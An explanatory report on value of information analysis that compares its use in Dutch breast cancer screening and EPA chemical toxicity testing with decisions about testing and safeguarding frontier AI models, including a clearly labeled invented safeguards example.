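# Is value of information analysis harder to use for frontier AI risk than in other fields?

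## What value of information analysis calculates and what it needs

Value of information (VOI) analysis estimates how much a decision would improve, on average, if the decision-maker learned something before making it. This helps show which studies are worth paying for. Robert Schlaifer, Howard Raiffa and Ronald Howard developed the method from 1959 onwards as part of Bayesian decision theory, which combines probabilities with the consequences of acting on them. Health economists adapted it around 2000 to decide which clinical studies to fund, and have since refined it a good deal. However, Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020) note in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, a report for the health economics society ISPOR, that its uptake in real decisions remains limited.

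Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raises the same kind of choice. Developers and government AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test what models can do, tend to do, or help people to do. These tests, called evaluations, take money, staff and time, and some bear directly on whether a company should release a model and with what protections. VOI analysis could in principle rank evaluations. Whether it is harder to use here than in medicine or chemical safety depends on what goes into the calculation.

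### The inputs

A VOI calculation starts from a decision with at least two options. A health service might choose between starting a cancer screening programme and carrying on without one. The analyst then lists the uncertain facts that could affect which option is best. For screening, *Value of Information* (Minelli and Baio, 2015) lists the accuracy of the screening test, the prevalence of the cancer, and the costs and health benefits of the care that follows. Each uncertain fact needs a probability distribution.

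Each outcome also needs a value, in a unit that lets gains offset losses. Health economists mostly use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which combines length and quality of life. In the UK, an intervention counts as cost-effective if it costs no more than about £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. Minelli and Baio concede that QALYs rest on strong assumptions about people's preferences, but consider them a "convenient common currency" for comparing treatments across diseases.

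The remaining input is the study under consideration: what it would measure, and how often it would give the wrong answer.

Probabilities are hard to specify when there is little evidence. Fenwick and colleagues advise analysts not to leave out a quantity because nobody has measured it, since leaving it out has the same effect as assuming that its value is certain. They recommend giving it a wide distribution instead, based on expert judgement if no data exist. In Bayesian terms, this distribution is a prior, which describes how probable a person thinks each value is before seeing the new evidence.

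### Three measures of value

Fenwick and colleagues introduce the idea with bags of money. One of two bags holds $100 and the other is empty. A player who picks blind can expect $50, and a player who looks into one bag first is sure of $100, so the look is worth $50. With five bags and one prize, a blind pick is worth $20 and full knowledge adds $80. Looking into three of the five raises the expected prize to $80, a gain of $60. If the three looks cost $25 in total, the player is $35 better off on average.

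Rothery, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analytical Methods*, the companion report, give the general formulas. Let d stand for an option, θ for all the uncertain facts together, and U(d, θ) for the value of choosing d when the facts are θ. E is the probability-weighted average, and max picks the highest value among the options. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the VOI of removing all uncertainty:

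EVPI = E[ max U(d, θ) ] − max E[ U(d, θ) ]

The two terms differ only in whether the decision-maker chooses before or after learning the facts. In the first term, the decision-maker learns the facts and then chooses, and the result is averaged over what those facts might be. In the second, the decision-maker has to choose first and gets the average result of that choice. Since no study removes all uncertainty, EVPI is an upper limit on what any study can be worth. An analyst who finds that a study would cost more than the EVPI can reject it without further analysis.

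Often the interest lies in a single input, φ, while the rest stay uncertain. The EVPI for that input (health economists write EVPPI, for "partial perfect information") is:

EVPPI(φ) = E{ max E[ U(d, θ) | φ ] } − max E[ U(d, θ) ]

Here the outer average runs over the possible values of φ, and the inner one over everything that remains unknown once φ is settled. A real study yields imperfect data, X, and the expected value of sample information (EVSI) has the same form with X in place of φ:

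EVSI = E{ max E[ U(d, θ) | X ] } − max E[ U(d, θ) ]

For a study that informs only φ, the EVSI cannot exceed the EVPPI of φ, which in turn cannot exceed the EVPI.

Most real problems can't be solved analytically, so analysts use simulation. To estimate EVPI, they draw perhaps 10,000 possible states of the world and value every option in each. They average the value of the best option in each state, then subtract the average value of the single option that has the highest average across all states. In the standard method for EVSI, the analyst simulates a data set that the study might produce, revises the probabilities, runs a second simulation to find the best option, and repeats the whole process thousands of times. Faster methods now exist, but the analyst still has to build the underlying model.

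These figures are for one decision. If the same information would guide many decisions, the analyst multiplies the value by the number of decisions, giving later ones less weight. In an example from Fenwick and colleagues, perfect information about three treatments is worth 2 QALYs per patient. With 100 patients a year for five years, that comes to 943 QALYs after discounting, or $47 million at $50,000 per QALY. They warn that VOI estimates can be highly sensitive to the time horizon, here five years, and that the 10 to 20 years common in published studies have no clear justification.

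### An invented example: which safeguards to use

The example below and its numbers are invented. A developer is about to release an AI model and can give it standard or strong safeguards. Strong safeguards cost 1 unit. A dangerous model with only standard safeguards causes a loss of 20 units, which strong safeguards would prevent entirely. The developer's prior probability that the model is dangerous is 3%.

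With standard safeguards the expected loss is 0.03 × 20 = 0.60. With strong safeguards it is 1, the price of the safeguards. On present knowledge the developer should therefore choose standard safeguards. The expected losses are equal when the probability of danger is 1/20, or 5%. This is the action threshold, above which a decision-maker would pay for the precaution. Meteorologists have the same rule for decisions such as whether to protect a road against ice. Richardson shows in *Predictability and economic value* that the decision-maker should act when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents.

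A developer with perfect information would use strong safeguards only in the 3% of cases where the model is dangerous, for an expected loss of 0.03. The EVPI is therefore 0.60 − 0.03 = 0.57, which is the most that any test could be worth for this one release.

Now suppose the developer can run a test that detects a dangerous model with probability 10/19, or about 53%, and raises a false alarm on a safe model with probability 1/19, or about 5%. These fractions keep the arithmetic simple, because a positive result multiplies the odds of danger by ten and a negative result halves them. The prior odds are 3 to 97. A positive result raises them to 30 to 97, or a probability of 23.6%, and a negative result lowers them to 1.5 to 97, or 1.5%. The action threshold lies between these two probabilities, so the developer should choose strong safeguards after a positive result and standard ones after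 a negative result.

| Model | Test result | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Positive | 0.0158 | 1 | 0.016 |
| Dangerous | Negative | 0.0142 | 20 | 0.284 |
| Safe | Positive | 0.0511 | 1 | 0.051 |
| Safe | Negative | 0.9189 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | | 0.351 |

The expected loss falls from 0.60 to 0.351, so the EVSI is about 0.249, or roughly 44% of the EVPI. Most of the remaining loss comes from dangerous models that the test misses.

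A formula for storm and frost warnings gives the same figure. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) starts with the expected loss of never acting, subtracts what correct warnings save, and adds what false alarms cost. For the safeguards, this is 0.60 − 0.30 + 0.051 = 0.351.

Danger is the only uncertain fact so far, so its EVPPI equals the EVPI. Suppose the size of the loss is also uncertain, and is either 10 or 30 units with equal probability. Learning only the size of the loss would be worth nothing to this developer, because at a 3% chance of danger the expected loss from standard safeguards would be 0.30 or 0.90, both below 1. The loss would have to exceed about 33 units before knowing it changed the decision.

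These calculations assume a risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares only about the average outcome. In Stephenson's example of 30 forecasts of a rare hazard, the warning system with the lowest expected loss has a false alarm rate of 8%, but the best rate for a user who mainly wants to avoid very large total losses is 23%. A developer or government worried about catastrophe may well resemble the second user, and would then want a more sensitive test than one chosen to minimize average loss.

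### Results that cannot change the choice

Information has value only if it could change the decision, which is why learning the size of the loss has zero value. If the developer's prior were 0.3% instead of 3%, a positive result would raise it almost tenfold, to 2.9%, but that is still below the 5% threshold. The developer would choose standard safeguards whatever the result, so the EVSI would be zero. It would also be zero at a prior of 20%, because even a negative result would leave an 11% chance of danger, and the developer would choose strong safeguards either way. This test has value only for priors between about 0.5% and 9.5%.

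Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derived two such limits for a medical test. If the probability of disease is below the lower limit, a doctor should neither test nor treat, and if it is above the upper limit, a doctor should treat without testing. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for physicians, gives the example of a patient with typical angina, whose chance of coronary artery disease is about 90%. An abnormal exercise test raises it to 98% and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would start treatment at 76%, so for them the test does not affect the decision to treat.

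The rarer a danger is, the better a test has to be at telling it apart from a false alarm. By Stephenson's condition, acting on warnings beats never acting only if the hit rate is a large enough multiple of the false alarm rate. For the safeguards decision, the multiple has to exceed 1.7 at a prior of 3%, and 17.5 at a prior of 0.3%. The invented test has a multiple of 10, which is enough at the first prior but not at the second.

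A study can also be worthless for a decision because it measures the wrong thing. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for organisations choosing which AI trials to fund, gives the example of a "shadow run", in which the organisation can observe the system's errors but not the value it would bring. Such a trial has an EVSI of zero for questions of value, but it may still be worth funding for what it reveals about risk.

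VOI can give no value to a result that teaches people something, because it covers only the decision in the model. The same result might matter for another release, for a regulator or for basic research, but to count those uses an analyst has to add them as further decisions. This is one reason for caution about ranking AI evaluations on a single scale. According to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), the informational value of an evaluation has several dimensions, and no single metric can capture it. This is a sound objection to claiming that an evaluation has one VOI for all purposes. The objection is weaker once an analyst has fixed the decision, the options and the values, because the calculation then weighs the different kinds of information by their effect on that decision.

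### Why a ratio is enough

The example needs only the ratio of loss to safeguard cost, which is 20 to 1, not the dollar amounts. If strong safeguards cost $1 million and the loss is $20 million, the action threshold is 5%. If both figures are a thousand times larger, the threshold is still 5%, and the test still provides 44% of the value of perfect information.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the medical version of the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. For the safeguards, B is 19 (a loss of 20 avoided, less the cost of 1) and H is 1, which gives 1/20 again.

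A decision-maker can also start by naming the probability at which they would act, without putting a price on outcomes such as death. According to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, when a patient with a suspected blood clot in the lung is allergic to the contrast agent for the definitive test, many physicians say they would start anticoagulants at a 5 to 10% chance of a clot. This threshold implies a trade-off between untreated clots and needless treatment.

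*Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calculates an EVPI in this way for a statistical model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. Patients whose predicted risk is above 2% get more aggressive treatment, a threshold that makes one correctly treated patient worth 49 needless treatments. On data from 500 patients, using the model looked slightly better than treating everyone, but there was a 24% probability that treating everyone was better. Removing that uncertainty would be worth 0.0005 correctly treated patients per decision. Over the about 800,000 heart attacks in the US each year, this is equivalent to 400 more patients correctly treated or 19,600 fewer treated needlessly. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues,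 2024) extends the approach to EVSI, so that researchers can compare studies of different sizes.

The same method works for the safeguards. At a 5% threshold, one correct warning is worth 19 false alarms. Net of false alarms, the test yields about 0.0131 correct warnings per release. Each saves 19 units, so the test is again worth 0.249 units per release.

The ratio still depends on a value judgment, because somebody has to state it and people may disagree widely about what it should be. A developer with a threshold of 0.1% and a prior of 3% would choose strong safeguards whatever this test found, and so would pay nothing for it. A ratio also cannot show whether money should go to an AI evaluation or to a cancer trial, because that comparison needs a common unit such as the QALY.

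### When a barrier counts as worse

A study is worth running if its EVSI, multiplied by the number of decisions it will inform, exceeds its cost. If the invented test costs 0.10 units, the developer's net gain is 0.149. By this standard, a barrier is worse for frontier AI if it does more than in other fields to remove an input the calculation needs, lower the value of the answer, or raise the cost of obtaining it. A barrier does not count as worse merely because it is new or uncomfortable, nor if it is equally serious in medicine.

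Five features of frontier AI might make value of information analysis harder to use. The first is that the systems change fast. A test result that holds for one model but not its successor informs fewer decisions, so its total value is lower. Decision analysts have long been concerned with how information ages, which is the subject of *Information Perishing and Replenishment*, a report from Ronald Howard's research programme for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency.

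The decision window, the time in which evidence can still affect a decision, is also short. Suppose the hypothetical test has only a 40% chance of finishing before the release date. Its expected value then drops to just under 0.10 units, so it is no longer worth running at a price of 0.10 units.

Catastrophic outcomes also have no agreed value, so the analysis could lack an input it needs unless decision-makers can at least agree on an action threshold. Disagreement about the prior probability of danger could cause a similar problem. Three advisers who put that probability at 0.3%, 3% and 20% would value the same test at zero, 0.249 and zero respectively, and the developer would have to decide whose figure to use.

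The last feature is that few people are trained to do this work for AI. Fenwick and colleagues name a lack of capacity as one cause of the method's limited use in health care, so the question is whether the shortage is more severe for AI. Analysts' time also has to be counted against the benefit of the analysis. If valuing the invented test took time worth more than 0.249 units, that would exceed the most the test could gain for that release.

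## Dutch breast cancer screening: the barriers where the method is best established

Judging whether a shortage of analysts, or any other barrier, is worse for frontier AI requires a comparison with a field where VOI analysis has more support. Dutch health care is a good baseline. Economists there routinely assess whether treatments and tests are worth paying for, which is called health technology assessment (HTA). A public body, Zorginstituut Nederland, publishes guidelines for this work and advises on reimbursement. Dutch researchers have also studied why decision-makers use VOI so little.

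### A choice between two kinds of X-ray

One case concerns whether the Dutch national breast cancer screening programme should switch from digital mammography, a two-dimensional X-ray, to digital breast tomosynthesis, a newer technique that produces a pseudo-three-dimensional image. Researchers expect tomosynthesis to find more cancers, but they also expect its images to take longer to read.

*Cost-effectiveness of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis in Population-based Breast Cancer Screening* (Sankatsing, Juraniec and colleagues, 2020) compares tomosynthesis with digital mammography. If the health system will pay €20,000 per life-year gained, tomosynthesis has a 36% probability of being the more cost-effective option. At €35,000, the probability is 66%. The option more likely to be cost-effective therefore changes between two thresholds that differ by less than a factor of two. At either threshold,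 a committee that chose the likelier option would have about a one in three chance of being wrong.

These probabilities don't show how much a wrong choice would cost. Manuela Joore, who co-wrote the screening study, illustrated this in Zorginstituut Nederland's *Bijeenkomst herziene richtlijn voor het uitvoeren van economische evaluaties in de gezondheidszorg* (2024), the slides from a meeting on new guidelines. Her example has ten simulated runs of two treatments, with health gains converted to euros and costs subtracted. Treatment B is worth €26,106 per patient on average and treatment A €25,589, so B is the better choice on present knowledge. A is better in three of the ten runs, but only by €103, €67 and €105. The EVPI is therefore €27 per patient. With 1,000 patients a year for five years, that comes to €135,000 before discounting, which would not pay for a large trial, even though the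 chance of error is 30%.

Joore's slides describe this calculation as "super simple", and once an analyst has run the simulation, it is. The difficulties lie mostly elsewhere.

### Watching a committee at work

Grimm, Pouwels and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation Barriers to Value of Information Analysis in Health Technology Decision Making*, followed the use of VOI in the tomosynthesis decision. They attended steering committee meetings, met regularly with the analysts, and listed barriers to using VOI. They analysed these with an established model of how innovations spread, and proposed remedies. They then discussed the barriers and remedies in a workshop with representatives of patients, clinicians, regulators, policy advisers, researchers and industry.

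The workshop agreed on five groups of barriers:

- the characteristics of VOI analysis itself
- stakeholders' attitudes
- the skills and knowledge of analysts and policy-makers
- the readiness of the wider system
- implementation within the organisation

Only the first group is about the method. The proposed remedies also go beyond the method and include organisational change, cultural change and knowledge transfer as well as better tools.

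Some of the barriers arose before the VOI calculation. Grimm and colleagues saw problems in formulating the objective of the assessment, in economic modelling, and in the broader assessment of uncertainty. A VOI calculation requires the decision and the model to be already defined. If one committee member thought the task was to decide whether to replace mammography and another thought it was to choose a trial design, they would be considering different options, so the same information would have a different value for each of them. Better VOI software would not resolve this. Some apparent resistance to VOI may therefore be a more general difficulty with decision analysis.

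The study's strength is that the researchers observed the discussions directly and did not have to rely on people's memories. However, it covers a single decision, and four of its seven authors also worked on the 2020 cost-effectiveness study. Researchers who want a method to spread may also record an objection as a barrier when a committee member would consider it reasonable.

### Complaints from researchers, officials and drug companies

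In *Use of Value of Information in Healthcare Decision Making*, Bindels, Ramaekers and colleagues (2015) collected more specific complaints, this time about using VOI in decisions to reimburse drugs. In 2014 they held three two-hour focus groups with 13 researchers, five policy-makers and seven representatives of drug companies. Seven of the 25 participants had no experience with VOI, and only four, all researchers, had much.

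Several complaints were about the analysis. Some participants doubted that VOI adds much to the simulations that analysts already run, though Joore's example partly addresses this doubt. Researchers objected that VOI often leaves out structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether the model has the right form, such as which treatments it compares and which events it includes. Policy-makers also wanted to consider other unknowns, such as how doctors would prescribe a drug in practice. Some calculations took a long time to run.

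All three groups said that the study VOI identifies as best may be impossible to carry out. A rare disease may have too few patients for a trial. If every patient already takes the drug, nobody is left for a comparison group, and if patients badly need it, withholding it would be unethical. Bindels and colleagues reply that analysts should apply VOI only to feasible studies. This answers much of the complaint, because analysts can choose which studies to assess. It does not help when the only feasible studies are uninformative, but a low EVSI is then the correct result.

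Other complaints were about people and organisations. The company representatives considered VOI complex and said that policy-makers had limited knowledge of how to interpret it. They recalled a case in which decision-makers ignored VOI results when deciding on further research. Both researchers and companies thought VOI was pointless unless decision-makers used the results, including a result that more research was not worthwhile. The participants agreed that there should be criteria for when to perform VOI, but did not agree on what they should be. The companies also wanted to settle in advance how much each party would pay for additional research.

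The focus group was small, drew on the project team's professional contacts, and recorded only opinions, so Bindels and colleagues also checked what had happened in practice. Under a Dutch policy of the time, expensive hospital drugs received provisional funding for four years while researchers gathered more data. None of the five cases they reviewed included a VOI analysis, although VOI seems well suited to deciding which data to gather.

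The first dossiers in these cases date from 2006 and 2007, before Dutch guidance first proposed VOI for this purpose in 2008, so its absence from them is less surprising. But the 2011 reassessments also lacked VOI. By then all five had a probabilistic simulation, so an EVPI would have taken little extra work.

Researchers collected additional data in every case. For two drugs for Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder, they ran an observational study, and the reassessment put the cost per unit of health gained at about €3.3 million. If the first estimate was anywhere near that figure, more data could hardly have made the drugs look cost-effective, so the study's VOI for a decision based on cost-effectiveness would have been close to zero. Focus group participants made the same general point about extremely high or low cost-effectiveness ratios. The study may still have been useful for other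 reasons, such as price negotiations or clinical knowledge.

### From recommendation to requirement

Some policy-makers in the focus groups feared that nobody would use VOI if it stayed optional, and later events support this fear. In 2016 the Dutch guideline recommended an EVPI for model-based evaluations whenever it was uncertain which option was cost-effective. According to the slides from the 2024 meeting, companies could still leave it out of their dossiers, and Zorginstituut Nederland itself made only limited use of VOI.

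The revised guideline (Zorginstituut Nederland, 2024) makes EVPI and EVPPI part of the standard analysis. Analysts must multiply both by the number of patients the decision affects over at least five years. EVSI remains optional, and analysts need it only when further research is a serious possibility.

Knies, Feenstra and colleagues (2024) address several of the earlier complaints in *Onzekerheid en Value of Information analyses*, the guideline's technical supplement. To shorten computing time, they recommend SAVI, a free tool that estimates EVPPI from simulation results the analyst already has. Since people may disagree about the spending threshold, analysts show results for a range of thresholds, and they should also give structural uncertainty a probability distribution where they can.

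These solutions have limits. SAVI gives no standard error, so its accuracy is unclear. Analysts may present alternative scenarios if putting a distribution on structural uncertainty would take disproportionate work, but the EVPI then leaves that uncertainty out, as Knies and colleagues warn. The requirement ensures that decision-makers receive a VOI figure, but they may still ignore it, as they did in the case the drug companies described.

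In a conference abstract, *A Roadmap to the Use of Value of Information Analysis*, Grimm, Glynn and colleagues (2024) compared Australia, Canada, England and Wales, the Netherlands and Norway. They used public information, their own experience and consultations with HTA agencies. Of these countries, only the Netherlands required VOI in submissions from October 2024. The barriers they identified again concerned attitudes and knowledge, the analysis, and the decision process.

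Researchers and companies in the Dutch focus groups said they needed a fixed spending threshold to interpret VOI. A threshold makes the results easier to read, but the comparison between countries casts doubt on the popular explanation that VOI is not adopted for lack of one. The UK has long had a threshold, yet England and Wales do not require VOI. The Netherlands requires VOI, although it had no formally defined threshold in 2015.

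### What health care had, and what it lacked

The Dutch had at least a working version of every input that VOI needs. ISPOR's *Pharmacoeconomic Guidelines* list the QALY as the preferred outcome measure, and analysts derive it from a standard questionnaire and a Dutch set of values. The Dutch used informal figures for the spending threshold. *The New Dutch Guideline for Economic Evaluations in Healthcare* (Geuzinge, El Alili and colleagues) still lists these figures among the things that need updating.

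| Input | What the Dutch had | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measure | The QALY | Little, although the screening study used life-years |
| Spending threshold | Informal figures, such as €20,000 per QALY for prevention | A formal, up-to-date figure |
| Data | Clinical trials, patient registries and a national screening database | Feasible trials for some rare diseases and widely used drugs |
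| Modellers | Analysts able to run probabilistic simulations | VOI experience, especially among policy-makers |
| Recurring decision | Reassessment of expensive hospital drugs after four years | A commitment to use the results |

The pool of specialists was also small. Joore co-wrote the focus group study, the committee study, the screening analysis and the guideline's technical supplement, which is a reason not to treat the Dutch studies as fully independent.

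### Which barriers depend on the subject

Many of these barriers could arise in any organisation that has to choose between studies. The objective may be unclear, nobody may have agreed when to do the analysis or who pays for the research, and decision-makers may not intend to act on the answer. The organisation may also lack staff. *Innovating HTA* (2026) concludes that without investment in personnel, HTA agencies will have to keep prioritising some activities over others. An AI safety institute may well face all of these problems, as health agencies do.

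Other barriers depend on the subject of the analysis, such as whether a useful study is possible. In medicine, the number of patients and the ethics of withholding treatment often limit what researchers can study, but neither applies in the same way to testing software.

Structural uncertainty also varies by subject. Breast cancer researchers have an established simulation, MISCAN-Breast, for projecting the long-term effects of screening. In a field without a trusted model, structural uncertainty, which analysts find hardest to quantify, could be larger than all the uncertainty included in the EVPI. A low EVPI would then be poor evidence that research isn't worthwhile.

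Breast cancer screening and frontier AI risk also differ in the value placed on outcomes. Dutch analysts could disagree about the price of a life-year and still show their results at €20,000 and €35,000, because the plausible range is narrow enough to put on one chart. Bindels and colleagues point out that VOI can guide research without a fixed threshold as long as the results hold across the plausible range, which is less likely when the range is wider.

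Finally, subjects differ in how long an answer stays useful. Three years after the 2020 cost-effectiveness study, the Health Council of the Netherlands judged a proposed study of tomosynthesis scientifically sound and found that its benefits outweighed the possible risks to participants (*Population screening act tomosynthesis in the national breast cancer screening programme*, 2023). *The Screening Tomosynthesis Trial with Advanced Reader Methods (STREAM)* describes a plan to screen 17,275 women in two rounds, two years apart, and compare them with 86,400 women who had ordinary mammograms. The researchers justify the trial by uncertainty about how tomosynthesis affects cancer detection, the number of women called back, and cancers that appear between screenings. That uncertainty is a good reason to consider a trial, but it doesn't show how much the trial is worth.

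Such a slow study makes sense only if the choice between the two techniques will still matter when it ends. The Dutch guideline's minimum horizon of five years rests on a similar assumption. If the answer held for only one year instead of five, with the same number of patients affected each year, the population EVPI would fall by roughly four-fifths.

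## Chemical toxicity testing: a fast rough test against a slow precise one

The Dutch guideline accounts for time mainly through its minimum horizon of five years, and does not separately count the harm from waiting for an answer. Regulators of industrial chemicals have good reason to count it, because people keep absorbing a chemical while laboratories test it.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists more than 86,000 chemicals, about 42,000 of them in active commercial use. Only about 15% of the active ones have data from traditional animal tests, according to EPA's *Value of Information Case Study on the Human Health and Economic Trade-offs* (2023), a draft for outside review. In the standard long-term test, rodents receive the chemical for two years. EPA allows four years for the whole study and four more for the official assessment, and puts the cost of testing at $4 million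 per chemical.

In 2009 the US National Academy of Sciences recommended formal VOI methods for well-quantified decisions with very high stakes, clear decision rules and substantial risks from delay. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) presents such a method for toxicity tests. The EPA then used it to compare the traditional testing process with a much faster one.

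### How the model prices a delay

The model covers one chemical over 20 years and has four steps.

1. **Risk.** People differ in how much of the chemical they absorb and in how much they can tolerate. The risk is the share of people whose dose exceeds their tolerance.
2. **Testing.** The regulator starts with a wide prior for the average toxic dose, and a test narrows it. Exposure continues during the test, and for another two years while any new rule takes effect.
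3. **Decision.** The regulator acts on the revised estimate, which is still uncertain.
4. **Pricing.** The analyst multiplies the number of people harmed by a cost per case, adds the cost of controlling the chemical, and discounts future sums by 5% a year.

For the first step, Hagiwara and colleagues assume that both doses follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The risk R is then:

R = Φ[ (μ_exp − μ_tox) / √(σ_exp² + σ_tox²) ]

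Here μ_exp and μ_tox are the average absorbed and toxic doses on that scale, σ_exp and σ_tox are their spreads, and Φ converts the result into a probability.

The third step depends on the regulator. A cost-weighing regulator chooses the cut in exposure that minimizes the sum of health and control costs. A target-risk regulator ignores control costs. It cuts exposure by 90% if it is at least 95% sure that the risk exceeds a set target, such as one in a million, and otherwise does nothing.

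The analyst calculates the EVSI twice, first as if the result arrived immediately and then with the actual delay. The difference is the cost of delay. The net benefit is the second EVSI minus the price of the test.

Hagiwara and colleagues compared two hypothetical tests for a potentially fatal chemical. Test A takes one year and costs $5,000. Test B is more precise, but takes five years and costs $5 million. For a regulator that weighs costs and knows little about the chemical, an instant result from Test B would be worth $11.3 billion, against $9.8 billion for Test A. When the delay is included, Test A is still worth $7.0 billion, but Test B is worth minus $2.3 billion. A negative value means the regulator would do better to act immediately on what it already knows. Even perfect information would have a negative value if it took five years to get.

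When the regulator knew more at the start, the slower test (Test B) had a slightly higher net benefit than the faster one, $696 million against $646 million. With this narrower prior, the best immediate cut in exposure was 24% instead of 73%, so postponing it cost less.

### Five days of dosing against two years

EPA's faster process is the Transcriptomic Assessment Product. Laboratory staff give rats the chemical for five days and measure gene activity in 12 tissues. They look for the dose below which gene activity shows no coordinated changes that might indicate harm. From this they calculate a daily dose unlikely to harm people, which the traditional process also produces.

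| | Gene-activity test | Traditional assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing of animals | 5 days | 2 years |
| Time to a finished assessment | About 6 months | About 8 years |
| Cost of testing | About $200,000 | About $4 million |
| Remaining uncertainty about the toxic dose | A factor of 2.5 to 3.8 | A factor of 2.1 |

The last row converts EPA's standard deviations into multiples of the dose. Before any test, the uncertainty is a factor of about eight. The higher figure for the gene-activity test allows for disagreement between its results and those of two-year studies.

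EPA took its prior from 1,522 combinations of chemicals and health effects, and its exposure levels from a model of 1,578 chemicals. For its baseline scenarios, EPA assumed that a case of illness costs $10,000 a year and that the whole US population is exposed. Alternative scenarios use $1,000 for milder illness and $110,000 for death, which is EPA's $8.8 million value of a statistical life spread over 80 years.

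*The Scientific Underpinnings of the EPA Transcriptomic Assessment Product (ETAP)*, a presentation by Harrill (2024), gives the final results. EPA ran 360 scenarios, half for each kind of regulator. For the cost-weighing regulator, the fast test was best in 82% of scenarios and not testing was best in the other 18%. The target-risk regulator needed no test in 7% of scenarios. In the rest, the fast test had a higher net benefit than the slow one in 89% and a higher return per dollar in 99%.

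The table shows net benefits in billions of dollars for three of the nine baseline exposure groups, those in which exposure varies moderately from person to person.

| Average exposure | Cost-weighing: fast | Cost-weighing: slow | Target-risk: fast | Target-risk: slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12.9 | 8.9 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Medium | 100.9 | −25.9 | 217.1 | 134.7 |
| High | −9.8 | −848.9 | 1,403.2 | 668.8 |

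In the medium group, an instant result from the fast test would be worth about $112 billion to the cost-weighing regulator, and one from the slow test about $143 billion. Delay costs $11 billion for the fast test and $169 billion for the slow one. The slow test's extra precision is worth about $31 billion, far less than its delay costs.

The 82% depends on which scenarios EPA chose to run, so it is not the probability that the fast test would be best for a given chemical. In the 2023 draft, more than half of the scenarios came from dividing the same exposure data into finer groups. EPA also assumed that a chemical is present in every product of the relevant type, which probably overstates exposure and therefore the cost of waiting. EPA estimated the fast test's internal error from only 14 chemicals, compared with 584 data sets for the slow test. However, EPA counted no staff costs for writing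 the traditional assessment, which favored the slow test.

EPA developed both the fast test and the analysis that favored it, although an outside panel reviewed a draft of the analysis in July 2023. The agency adopted the test in March 2024, a few months before the final analysis was published in *EPA Value of Information Report* (Devito, Harrill and colleagues, 2024). It is unclear how much the VOI results influenced the decision to adopt the test.

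### When the fast test lost

When average exposure is high, the cost-weighing regulator would eliminate exposure based on what is already known, and waiting even six months for the fast test does more harm than the result can make up for. In the table's high-exposure group, the fast test's information is worth about $59 billion, but the delay costs $69 billion.

For the target-risk regulator, the fast test did worse than the slow one when exposure was low. A rough result rarely makes this regulator 95% sure that a small risk exceeds the target, and an eight-year wait does little damage when few people are being harmed. The fast test usually still had the better return per dollar, which matters to an agency with a fixed budget because it could run 20 fast tests for the price of one slow one.

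The result also depended on the price assigned to each case of illness. In the draft's medium-exposure scenario, both tests were worthwhile for the cost-weighing regulator at $1,000 per case, and the fast one was better. At $10,000 only the fast test was worthwhile, and at $110,000 neither was. For the target-risk regulator, a higher price raised the value of both tests in proportion, so the fast test remained the better one.

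The time horizon also affects how much a faster test is worth. *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty*, a related cost-effectiveness study, compares fivefold improvements in tests. Cutting cost fivefold always gave a fivefold benefit, because the same budget covered more chemicals. Over short horizons, cutting duration fivefold gave a benefit many times larger. An AI model that its developer will soon replace has a very short horizon by the standards of chemicals, so slow tests are at a greater disadvantage.

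### The delay penalty for an AI release

The safeguards example can include the same penalty. There, the expected loss was 0.60 units without the test and 0.351 with it, a gain of 0.249. Now suppose the test takes a quarter of the release period, the model runs with standard safeguards in the meantime, and losses and safeguard costs build up evenly over time. The expected loss is:

0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.351 = 0.413

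The delay lowers the test's value by about 0.062 units, to 0.60 − 0.413 = 0.187. In general, a test that takes a fraction t of the release period keeps a fraction 1 − t of its value.

A perfect test that takes a fraction t of the release period would be worth 0.57 × (1 − t), which equals the rough test's value of 0.187 when t is about 67%. The developer should prefer the perfect test as long as it takes less than two-thirds of the release period. Precision is worth more here than in EPA's medium-exposure case because the invented rough test is cruder. It provides 44% of the value of perfect information, whereas EPA's fast test provided nearly 80% of the value of the slow one before accounting for delay.

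The penalty is larger if the developer should already be using strong safeguards. At a prior of 8%, strong safeguards are the better choice on present knowledge, with an expected loss of 1, against 1.6 for standard ones. An instant test result would reduce the expected loss to 0.848, so it would be worth 0.152. If the developer uses standard safeguards while waiting, the expected loss becomes:

0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 0.848 = 1.036

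This is worse than using strong safeguards throughout without a test. If the developer uses strong safeguards while waiting, the loss is 0.886 and the test is worth 0.114. The loss from delay depends on the precautions in place during the test as well as on the test's length. EPA's cost-weighing regulator could not limit exposure while it waited, which is why slow tests so often had negative values. AI developers can use safeguards while they wait. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with strong safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them.

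The formula also assumes that the developer can change the safeguards after release. If the developer has published the model's weights for anyone to download, a late result may be worth nothing for this decision.

### What a decision about a frontier model lacks

The EPA calculation was possible because there were standard dose-response models and an accepted price for health losses, and because the decision recurs. Decisions about frontier models lack the first two and recur only in part.

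Dose-response models let EPA convert a test result into an expected number of people harmed. No comparable standard formula converts an AI evaluation score into a probability of catastrophe. EPA could also estimate each test's error from earlier studies. The invented AI test detects 53% of dangerous models, but evaluators would need a set of models already known to be dangerous or safe to measure such a rate for a real test.

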